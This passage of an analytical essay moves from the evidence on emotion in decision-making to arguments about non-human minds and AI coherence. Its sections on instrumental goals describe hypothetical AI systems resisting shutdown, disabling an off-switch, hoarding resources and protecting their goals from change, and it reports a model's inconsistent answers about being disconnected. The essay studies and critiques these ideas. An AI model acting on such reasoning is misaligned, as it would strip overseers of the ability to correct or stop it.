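Later research gives the bodily signals modest support at best. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) reviewed 20 studies and combined the results of 15. Across those 15, sweating before a choice correlated with success in the game at 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the differences between players. Researchers reported following standard procedures in only a few of the studies. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* found that players' learning followed what they knew, not differences in their bodily responses. In *Testing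 the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, losses produced more sweating in one experiment and gains produced more in the other.

The weak correlation is a bigger problem for a theory about sweat and heartbeats than for the general idea that emotion helps people decide, because Damasio allowed that the brain could represent a bodily state without the body changing. This possibility makes the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to test.

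### The investment game

Emotional warnings can also be wrong. Most people refuse an even chance of gaining $200 or losing $150, although the gamble is worth $25 on average. *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested whether patients with less emotion would do better with bets like this.

Each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, the player could keep a dollar or invest it on the toss of a coin. Heads lost the dollar, and tails returned $2.50. The expected return from investing was therefore

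0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25

compared with $1 for keeping the money. Someone who invested every time could expect to finish with $25. They would finish below $20 only if they won fewer than eight tosses, which has a probability of about 13%.

The main group had damage to brain areas involved in emotion and had done badly on the Iowa task. The other patients had damage elsewhere.

| | Damage to emotion areas | Healthy people | Other brain damage |
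|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 15 | 19 | 7 |
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| After investing and losing | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| After investing and winning | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All the groups invested often at first. The healthy people then became more cautious, especially after losses, although losing one coin toss does not make losing the next more likely. A general dislike of risk could explain why someone invested less often, but not why losing one dollar made the healthy people so much less willing to risk another.

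The earnings exaggerate the difference because luck played a large part, so how often people invested is better evidence. Each investment adds 25 cents on average, so the three groups should have finished with about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00 given how often they invested. The main group was lucky and the other patients were very unlucky.

Healthy players might have miscalculated the value of investing. If they subtracted the dollar stake from the prize and forgot that they kept a dollar by not investing, they would have valued the investment at 0.5 × ($2.50 − $1) = 75 cents and thought it a bad bet. Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara (2005), in *The dark side of emotion in decision-making*, argue that this mistake would have made people invest less from the start, which they didn't. The same paper reports that 32 people in treatment for drug or alcohol dependence also invested in about 81% of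 rounds. Its healthy players have the same investment rates as those in the first paper, so the two comparisons don't seem to be independent.

The researchers inferred what players felt during the game from the location of the damage, rather than measuring it, and that inference is open to question. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* also found that a patient with this kind of damage did better than healthy people at a betting task, but it mentions earlier reports that such patients may react more strongly to chance outcomes. If so, the patients in the game may have felt their losses and ignored them.

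The game also never made investing a bad idea. If tails returned only $1.50, investing would be worth 75 cents a round, and a good player would keep the dollar. If the patients still invested five times out of six, their success in the original game would show a taste for risk that happened to suit it. Their failure on the Iowa task makes this a real possibility. Shiv and colleagues suggest instead that emotion may help when people don't know the odds, as in the Iowa task, and get in the way when they do. The two games differ both in whether risk pays and in whether players know the odds, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

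Shiv warns that outside the laboratory, patients with the same damage typically lose their jobs and their friends (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

### Moods from somewhere else

Other experiments produce an emotion that, unlike the emotion from a loss in the game, has nothing to do with the decision, and then test whether the decision changes. If it does, it is hard to argue that the emotion provided useful information.

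Charpentier, De Martino and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, showed people emotional or neutral cues before they decided whether to gamble. The emotional cues made people give more weight to losses, but only if they were not generally anxious. A small change in this weight can reverse a decision. In the gamble to gain $200 or lose $150, someone who counts each dollar lost as $1.20 would value the bet at

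0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × 1.2 × $150 = $10

and accept it. If an unrelated cue raised the weight to 1.5, the value would be −$12.50 and the same person would refuse. These weights are invented, but they show how a mood could change a choice without changing anything the person believes about the odds.

An effect that appears in only some of the participants is easier to find by chance, so it needs testing on new people before it can be treated as strong evidence. Other experiments don't all find the same kind of harm. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports that unrelated disgust interferes with choices on the Iowa task. *Unhappiness Intensifies the Avoidance of Frequent Losses While Happiness Overcomes It* found that unhappy people avoided frequent losses more strongly but did no worse overall on the same task.

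The design of the decks explains how a mood can change a player's choices without costing them money. According to *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, decks A and C carry penalties on half their cards, while B and D carry them on one card in ten. A player whose mood makes them dislike frequent losses may move from C to D, which pays just as well over ten cards. The change would cost them money only if they moved from C to B instead.

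### Information, ends and misfires

Some writers treat emotion as essential to good decisions. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* calls it a necessary condition for sound financial ones, mainly because of the Iowa patients. The investment game is evidence against that view if the view is meant to cover every decision. But the game doesn't show that emotion is generally harmful either. Comparing what a loss means in this game and in the one the Iowa patients played helps explain why.

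In the Iowa task, a large penalty is evidence that the deck is bad, so a player who becomes wary of it is usually right. In the investment game, a lost coin toss is not evidence about the next toss, so backing away after a loss is a mistake. Ordinary life is often more like the Iowa task, because a fishing spot or a business that has just done badly is often more likely to do badly again. A general tendency to back away after a loss may therefore serve people well, even though it loses them money in the investment game.

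An editorial, *Emotions and Cognition in Financial Decision-Making*, describes a trading simulation by Hinvest and colleagues in which whether emotion before a trade helped or harmed amateur investors depended on how the market behaved.

Emotions that set goals need a different test. A parent's love for a child can make the child's safety a goal, and that goal can't be factually wrong, though the parent may choose a foolish way to pursue it. Anger can involve both a belief and a goal. The belief that someone doesn't care about your welfare can be mistaken, and the goal of hurting them may conflict with other things you want more.

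An emotional decision can be intelligent, because "emotional" describes part of how a person reached the decision and "unintelligent" describes how badly it served their goals. A frightened person who runs from a fire is doing the intelligent thing, while an Iowa patient who calmly takes another card from a deck he knows is losing him money is acting unintelligently. Evidence that emotion influenced a choice supports the drives claim only if it also shows that the person did little reasoning, and most of these experiments weren't designed to measure that.

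## Arguments from human behaviour to non-human minds

The patients in the investment game had lost some of their emotional reactions but were human in every other way. A mind that did not evolve might never have had fear, anger or the wish for status at all. The projection claim, that human behaviour is a poor guide to how another intelligence would act, matters most for minds like that. Four arguments about them are common:

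- The dominance argument: humans crave dominance because natural selection favoured the craving, so a designed mind need not have it.
- The instrumental argument: a mind without that craving could still seek resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.
- The coherence argument: a more intelligent mind would be closer to an optimiser (a system that searches for the action scoring highest on a fixed objective), because others can exploit inconsistent preferences.
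- The precedent argument: the general intelligence we know best, our own, is not an optimiser, so we should not assume that the next one will be.

### The dominance argument

Steven Pinker makes the argument in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. It goes roughly like this:

- Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal. It does not supply the goal.
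- In humans, reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, because natural selection is competitive.
- People design AI systems, so an AI system can have the reasoning without those goals.

In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker wrote that stories of machine takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He also compares the fear of conquest by AI to a fear that jets, which already fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

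Other animals provide some evidence for this. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, concludes that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Its examples include female Asian elephants, which live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance either. The elephants are good evidence that the wish to dominate can vary independently of intelligence, since males and females of the same species presumably differ little in intelligence.

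AI systems may not escape natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that "competitive pressures among corporations and militaries" already select among them (quoted in *The Selfish Machine*). He expects this to make them selfish and hungry for power, like other evolved creatures. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* illustrates the pressure with OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, then sidelined its non-profit arm and joined the AI race. But that example shows competition changing a company, which need not make the company's products seek power. Customers and developers also decide which systems survive, and they may prefer obedient ones, as dog breeders often prefer obedient dogs. Hendrycks' argument is easier to defend if he claims only that competition can favour traits nobody planned.

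LeCun and Zador conclude that robots will remain under our command, but they argue against only one motive for disobeying, the desire to dominate. The weakest step in their argument is from "it would not want to dominate us" to "it would not take control from us". A robot could take control in pursuit of some other goal, just as a farmer who drains a marsh to grow rice destroys the frogs' home without wishing to dominate them.

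### Intelligence and final goals

Pinker shares his first premise with people who worry far more about AI than he does. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) develops this premise into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom argues that skill at planning can serve any goal, so a brilliant mind might want only to count the grains of sand on one island, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

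He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is really worth wanting, and would then want it. Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone would rule this out, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them.

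Bostrom also separates intelligence from richer notions of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but argues that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and that these abilities are what matter when trying to work out what he will do.

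Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goals can exist, both in theory, like AIXI, and as physically possible agents.

Neither version shows that strange goals are likely. Bostrom says that his thesis concerns what is possible, not how easy it would be to give a system a particular goal, though he thinks simple goals would be easier to build in than human values. The thesis supports the dominance argument because it implies that an intelligent mind could lack the human wish for power, but it also implies that the same mind could lack human kindness.

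### The instrumental argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no fear of death, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time if it stays on, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It could disable the switch first, which would guarantee that it stays on but take time and lower its chance of success to 88%. The chance that the coffee arrives is then

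- 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% if it leaves the switch alone
- 88% if it disables the switch

A robot that cares about nothing but coffee will disable the switch. But suppose that anyone who switches the robot off then makes the coffee herself, and that the robot's goal is for coffee to arrive by any means. Leaving the switch alone now gives

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 92%

so the robot does better to leave it. Whether it resists depends on exactly what it wants and on what will happen if it stops.

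Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his view, a system with a goal will try to understand and improve itself, and will protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

These are better called instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with many other goals. They differ from drives such as hunger or fear because they come from a calculation of what serves the system's goals. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" for a similar reason. Filling in a tax return helps people with almost everything else they want, because it keeps them out of trouble, but we would not say that humans have a drive to do it.

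Bostrom's list of likely instrumental goals includes survival, resources, better technology, better thinking and unchanged final goals. An agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goals.

Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for unlimited resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will continue if no other action would serve its goal better.

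Bostrom also gives several limits. An agent might change its own goals to include keeping its promises, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. A program that can copy itself may not care whether a particular copy survives. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to use them, or whose rivals have already taken them. Intelligence is not always worth having either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

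The argument's weakest step is its assumption that a system has goals about the wider world and considers actions in it. A chess program might win more games if it had more memory, but a standard one never tries to get any, because it searches only among chess moves. The phrase "of any design" is therefore too strong. The argument still applies to systems that can plan in the real world, and people have good reason to build them because they would be very useful.

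Pinker objects instead that the paperclip story requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can rewire human brains but can't work out what its instructions meant. His point about testing is a good reason to think such a disaster less likely, although a system that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal could pass the tests and behave differently later. His point about misunderstanding fits badly with his own premise that being smart is not the same as wanting something, because a machine could understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it.

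### A money pump

Neither Pinker nor Bostrom needs to assume that a mind's preferences are perfectly consistent. The coherence argument is an attempt to show that an intelligent mind's preferences would be almost perfectly consistent.

Suppose someone prefers a pear to a plum, a plum to a fig, and a fig to a pear, and will always pay a cent to swap a fruit for one she likes better. She starts with a fig and a dollar.

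| Trade | She gives | She gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fig and 1 cent | Plum | 99 cents |
| 2 | Plum and 1 cent | Pear | 98 cents |
| 3 | Pear and 1 cent | Fig | 97 cents |

She agreed to every trade, but she now has the fruit she started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds she will have a fig and one cent. This cycle of trades is called a money pump. Someone who liked pears best and figs least would stop at the pear, having paid two cents for a fruit she prefers.

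Defenders of the coherence argument say that an intelligent agent would notice losses like these and remove the inconsistencies that cause them, until it chose as an optimiser would. Omohundro, for example, argues that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

But the fruit trader has easier ways to protect herself. She could look ahead before the third trade, see that it would take her back to the fig, and refuse. She could also stop trading with this person. Her preferences would still be circular, but nobody would be making money from them.

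Bostrom makes a similar point about people whose beliefs about probability are inconsistent, so that a clever bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that is certain to lose. If they don't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or never bet, they lose little by staying inconsistent and save effort that could be considerable. Among 100 goods there are 161,700 sets of three, and any of them might contain a circle. On Lieder and Griffiths's account of resource rationality, it would make sense to look for circles only where they are likely to cause large losses.

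### What the theorems assume

The coherence argument often relies on a theorem about expected utility by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem is that some utility function makes an agent's choices among gambles maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
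- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A or C to one with the same odds that gives B or C.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reports that writers on AI safety had been citing "coherence theorems" for about fifteen years. These theorems supposedly proved that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them proves what was claimed. The complete class theorem comes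 close because it concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the general claim more precisely and tries to prove it false.

The money pump is most convincing as an argument for transitivity, which the fruit trader's preferences lack. Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose a woman has won a week in Paris with $10 of spending money, and can't decide whether she would prefer a week in Tokyo. She isn't indifferent between the two, because then the $10 would settle the choice, and she would be just as undecided without it.

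She might swap Paris and the $10 for Tokyo, then swap Tokyo for Paris without the $10, and end up $10 worse off. Even though no utility function represents her preferences, she can avoid this loss just by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So maximising some utility function does not show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense.

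The first step sounds false but is easy to prove. Take any system, write down what it would do after every possible history, and define

U(history, action) = 1 if the system would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise.

Any system gets the highest possible score on a function that rewards exactly what it does. A robot that twitches aimlessly perfectly maximises the function that rewards those twitches. The fruit trader is also a perfect maximiser if she wants to go round in circles, paying a cent each time. By the same reasoning, Pinker's toadstool is brilliant if its goal is to stay where it is.

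A defender can reply by counting only preferences about results, such as which fruit the trader ends up with, which makes her choices inconsistent again. But the theorems give no reason to think that an intelligent system will care only about results. Other reasons to expect this are that people want systems that get things done, and that training that rewards results will tend to remove behaviour that wastes effort going round in circles. The argument then depends on these facts about developers and their methods rather than on the mathematics.

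The function that rewards the robot's twitches is also useless for prediction, because it only lists what the robot does. The short description "it wants checkmate" predicts what a chess program will do in positions nobody has seen before. We learn much more about a system by testing whether a short description of its goals predicts its behaviour in new situations than by testing whether it maximises some utility function.

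AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, nevertheless argues against Shah that the arguments imply a pressure towards such behaviour. That seems reasonable for a system that already has preferences about results and loses something by being inconsistent. But the pressure may be too weak to matter. The hot mess hypothesis, which holds that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, predicts that other factors outweigh it.

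### Adaptation-executers

The precedent argument relies on Cosmides and Tooby's idea that organisms carry out their adaptations rather than try to maximise their fitness. Fitness means success in passing on genes, and an adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped our ancestors do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the idea in his essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007).

Yudkowsky's example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, but people's taste buds have not changed. A scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could have eaten. If taste buds adjusted to promote fitness, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins might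 begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. This doesn't happen, because natural selection changes how common genes are over many generations and can't adjust one person's tastes to her diet.

This shows that humans do not maximise fitness, but they might still maximise something else, such as pleasure. The evidence against that comes from tests of consistent choice, though people can come closer to optimising in some settings than in others.

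Carrying out an adaptation is also compatible with optimising. Deep Blue only carried out its instructions, but those instructions made it search for the best move it could find. An adaptation could likewise be a mechanism for planning. *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes how evolution at first gave animals fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. Later it gave them drives such as hunger, and the animals worked out for themselves how to satisfy those drives. A person who opens a fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese is acting on hunger and what they have learned about fridges, not on an instinct to do that specific thing.

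*Contra "Strong Coherence"* gives a reason to expect that other minds will also fall short of being optimisers. It draws on a theory that values are influences that operate in particular contexts and strengthen when acting on them brings a reward. Someone who values dogs and diamonds can learn not to waste resources that would bring her more of both, without acquiring a single utility function that ranks every possible history of the universe and applies in every situation. If the theory is right about how values form, which is far from certain, a mind can become much better at sensible planning without becoming an optimiser.

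The precedent argument is weakest where it generalises from one species. Human brains evolved under tight limits on energy and had to grow inside a child, and computers have neither constraint. The argument also infers something about a different kind of mind from human behaviour. If the projection claim is right, such inferences are unreliable. Someone who says that AI won't crave power because it isn't human cannot also be confident that AI won't be an optimiser because humans aren't. The precedent is a good reason not to assume that the next intelligence will be an optimiser, but it doesn't give us much reason to assume the opposite.

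### What training leaves behind

The idea of adaptation-execution is more useful as a warning about trained systems. Training repeatedly adjusts a system and keeps whatever raises its score on some objective, much as natural selection kept whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. The resulting system may pursue neither a high score nor what its developers intended.

Suppose developers train two robots to find the way out of buildings, and every exit in those buildings has a green door. One robot learns to look for exits and the other to look for green things. Both score perfectly, so the developers can't tell them apart by their scores. In a building with a red exit and a green sofa, the second robot will go to the sofa, and making it more intelligent would only help it find a quicker route there.

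LeCun and Zador write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". That may be true, but the example shows that training can fail to set the intended goal without anyone noticing.

The comparison with evolution has limits. Developers can deliberately invent new tests, look inside the system and retrain it, which natural selection could not do. A single red door in training would have exposed the second robot. Many mismatches are also harmless. A robot that seeks out green sofas, for example, is more useless than dangerous. But developers have to think of the right test, and anticipating everything that might differ between training and the rest of the world is much harder than thinking of a red door.

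### Passions and perfect rationality

People who imagine a non-human mind can make two opposite mistakes. One is to give it human passions. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have treated her attractiveness as a fact about her that any creature would notice, but it depends on the observer's evolved tastes.

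This mistake is more serious for some minds than for others. An alien would at least have evolved, so Bostrom would not be surprised if it cared about food, injury or its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might even resent freeloaders. An AI need not care about any of these things, although a computer copy of a particular person's brain might keep that person's motives, unless the copying corrupted them. Anyone who makes the projection claim should therefore say which kind of non-human mind they mean.

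The opposite mistake is to assume that the mind is perfectly rational, which no known mind is. AIXI is perfectly rational, but it exists only in theory. Any real system has limited time and memory, so it must take shortcuts, though not necessarily the ones humans take. Someone who predicts its behaviour by asking what a perfect agent would do will expect it to follow plans that it never finds.

Taking passions away from a mind does not make it an optimiser, as the Iowa patients' bad choices show. Someone who avoids the first mistake, imagining that a machine feels fear or spite, can easily make the second, supposing that only pure reason remains.

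Suppose an operator tells a warehouse robot that she is about to switch it off. The robot might simply park itself in a corner because its training rewarded parking after messages like that. An observer who assumes it has human emotions will instead expect it to be afraid, while one who assumes it is perfectly rational will expect it to work out that it can't move boxes once it is off, and to resist. To find out why the robot behaves as it does, the operator would need to know how its makers trained it and see how it responds to a message it has never received before.

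## Whether more intelligent agents behave more consistently

Other minds would be easier to predict if intelligence had a regular effect on consistency. The coherence argument implies that more intelligent agents will be more consistent. In his hot mess hypothesis of 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

His main example was people, who seem to be the cleverest animals and yet constantly undermine their own plans. He also argued more generally that acting only in pursuit of one fixed goal is a very tight constraint, which should be harder for a system to satisfy as the system becomes more complicated. An amoeba can do so few things that nearly all of them help it to survive, while a person can pursue several unrelated aims at once.

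### The 2023 survey

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, first tested the idea. He asked four people to list well-known AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments, which gave him 60 entries. Five people then sorted these by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell any of them his hypothesis.

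The people judging coherence received one question worded in three ways: how well does a single fixed utility function explain the entry's behaviour, how well does the behaviour fit a consistent set of goals, and how far does the entry avoid undermining itself?

Among living things, among AI models and among organisations, the entries that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones that the other group ranked as less coherent. The pattern was less clear across these categories. For example, the second group ranked AI models as far less coherent than living things of similar judged intelligence.

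These ratings are the opinions of a small group of people who all had or were studying for doctorates and knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently.

His most important caveat is that people may not understand the plans of cleverer agents. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand less of what the crow is doing, so more of its behaviour looks pointless. This would produce the same rankings even if intelligence had no effect on coherence, and the survey cannot rule it out.

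The wording of the question is another problem. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the first two versions make people think of something with a simple, well-defined aim, so a thermostat can seem more coherent than Google. Only the third is about working against oneself. Someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment is incoherent in that sense, but someone with a dozen unrelated projects need not be. More intelligent agents might therefore have more varied goals without sabotaging themselves more.

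The choice of entries may also have created part of the pattern. Suppose companies become famous by being either very clever or very single-minded. Most famous companies that are not single-minded will then be clever, so the two traits will seem opposed among them even if they are unrelated among companies in general. This explanation works less well for plants and animals, because a species doesn't have to be clever to be listed.

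Measurements of people's choices weakly suggest the opposite. In the Dutch study by Choi and colleagues, people who did better on a short reasoning test chose slightly more consistently. The study used a narrower meaning of consistency than the survey's coherence, but it recorded what people did rather than what others thought of them.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a less coherent agent may achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By this measure, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effectiveness of 30. The second agent is less coherent but nearly four times as effective.

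### Two ways to be wrong

Hägele and colleagues wanted a measurement that did not depend on anyone's opinion. They gave AI models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The measure they were interested in is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

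error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose that the right answer is 0, and that three systems answer as follows.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 three times in four, otherwise −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

All three systems are equally wrong. Hägele and colleagues compare the one that always answers 1 to a machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and the one that answers at random to a "hot mess". For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probability a model assigns to each option, and the squared-error version gave similar results.

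This sense of coherence is much narrower than the survey's. It concerns only whether a system's errors repeat from one run to the next, not whether its preferences are consistent or its plans make sense.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models were current at the time of the research, in summer 2025, but newer models have since surpassed them. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, checked by automatic tests, and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

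Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in the software task. In an extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. Someone who asked only once could have concluded that the model wanted to survive, or that it didn't care.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the finding. One commenter on the forum post called it trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason for them to cause more consistent misbehaviour. But difficulty can also make the same mistake more common, as when most of a class falls for a trick question. In the multiple-choice data, both bias and variance were higher on questions that needed longer reasoning, and variance rose faster. So the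 result isn't true by definition, though it isn't very surprising.

To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* explains this differently. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions, and a person who answered them might show it too. The correlation would still hold, but there would be less reason to think that a model loses coherence because it thinks for longer.

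Another of the paper's results counts against the idea that the length of reasoning itself causes error-incoherence. When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. It should have risen if length were the cause. Hägele and colleagues suggest that allowing more reasoning may help models go back and correct their mistakes.

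Averaging several answers works better. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. If the system in the table that answers 1 three times in four averaged ten independent answers, its variance would fall from 0.75 to 0.075 and its bias² would stay at 0.25. Its error-incoherence would be

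0.075 ÷ (0.25 + 0.075) = 0.23

Averaging several runs is much less useful when a system acts in the world. If an agent deletes a customer's files in one run, nine other runs in which it leaves them alone do not restore them.

### Larger models

The hot mess hypothesis is about intelligence, so comparing smaller and larger models tests it more directly. Hägele and colleagues used model size as a stand-in for intelligence and acknowledge that it is an imperfect one.

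Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of general-knowledge questions. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. Their errors were less consistent on the hardest questions, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They found a similar pattern in the Gemma 3 family, but larger Llama 3 models did not make less consistent errors on the hardest questions.

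RobertM, who wrote the forum post, thinks the original abstract emphasised the wrong part of these results. It said that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but he points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions. He thinks the rises for Qwen3 are noise. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

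The trend was clearer in a separate experiment, in which the researchers trained small models of different sizes to copy a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

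RobertM reasonably objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to pursue something else. A small model that gets stuck halfway down a slope is not aiming for the middle of the slope. Similarly, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question about a chemical may only have learned a false fact. Low error-incoherence is therefore not evidence that a system has a goal of its own.

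Models' errors did not become steadily more or less consistent as the models got larger, so neither simple prediction fits the results well. But the coherence argument is about preferences and avoidable losses, so these results are only weak evidence against it.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that AI systems will act as optimisers: only a vanishingly small share of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to optimising one fixed objective. RobertM's post answers, in a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of writing grammatical English, which language models do very well because training does not pick systems at random. One of the paper's authors replied that this was the point, since developers have to work hard for almost any property they want. That seems right, but it leaves open how hard developers are working to make systems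 optimise consistently, and they have a financial reason to do so because systems that reliably finish long jobs are worth a lot of money.

### A nearly perfect system and a rock

The most basic objection is to the ratio itself. RobertM imagines a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is hardly ever wrong but has an error-incoherence of almost 1. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0, and he says a rock would also count as extremely coherent.

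The problem is easy to see with a task that an agent either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the share of runs that the agent passes. Its average result falls short of the target by 1 − p, so

- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p × (1 − p)
- error = 1 − p

Variance divided by error is then p, so an agent's error-incoherence on a single task of this kind equals its success rate.

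*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. It scores consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success on the task.

| Share of runs the agent passes | Error-incoherence | Consistency of results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
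| 90% | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The agent that passes 99% of the time has very consistent results, even though its errors are very inconsistent. Most people who heard that an agent was "99% incoherent" would not imagine one that almost always passes.

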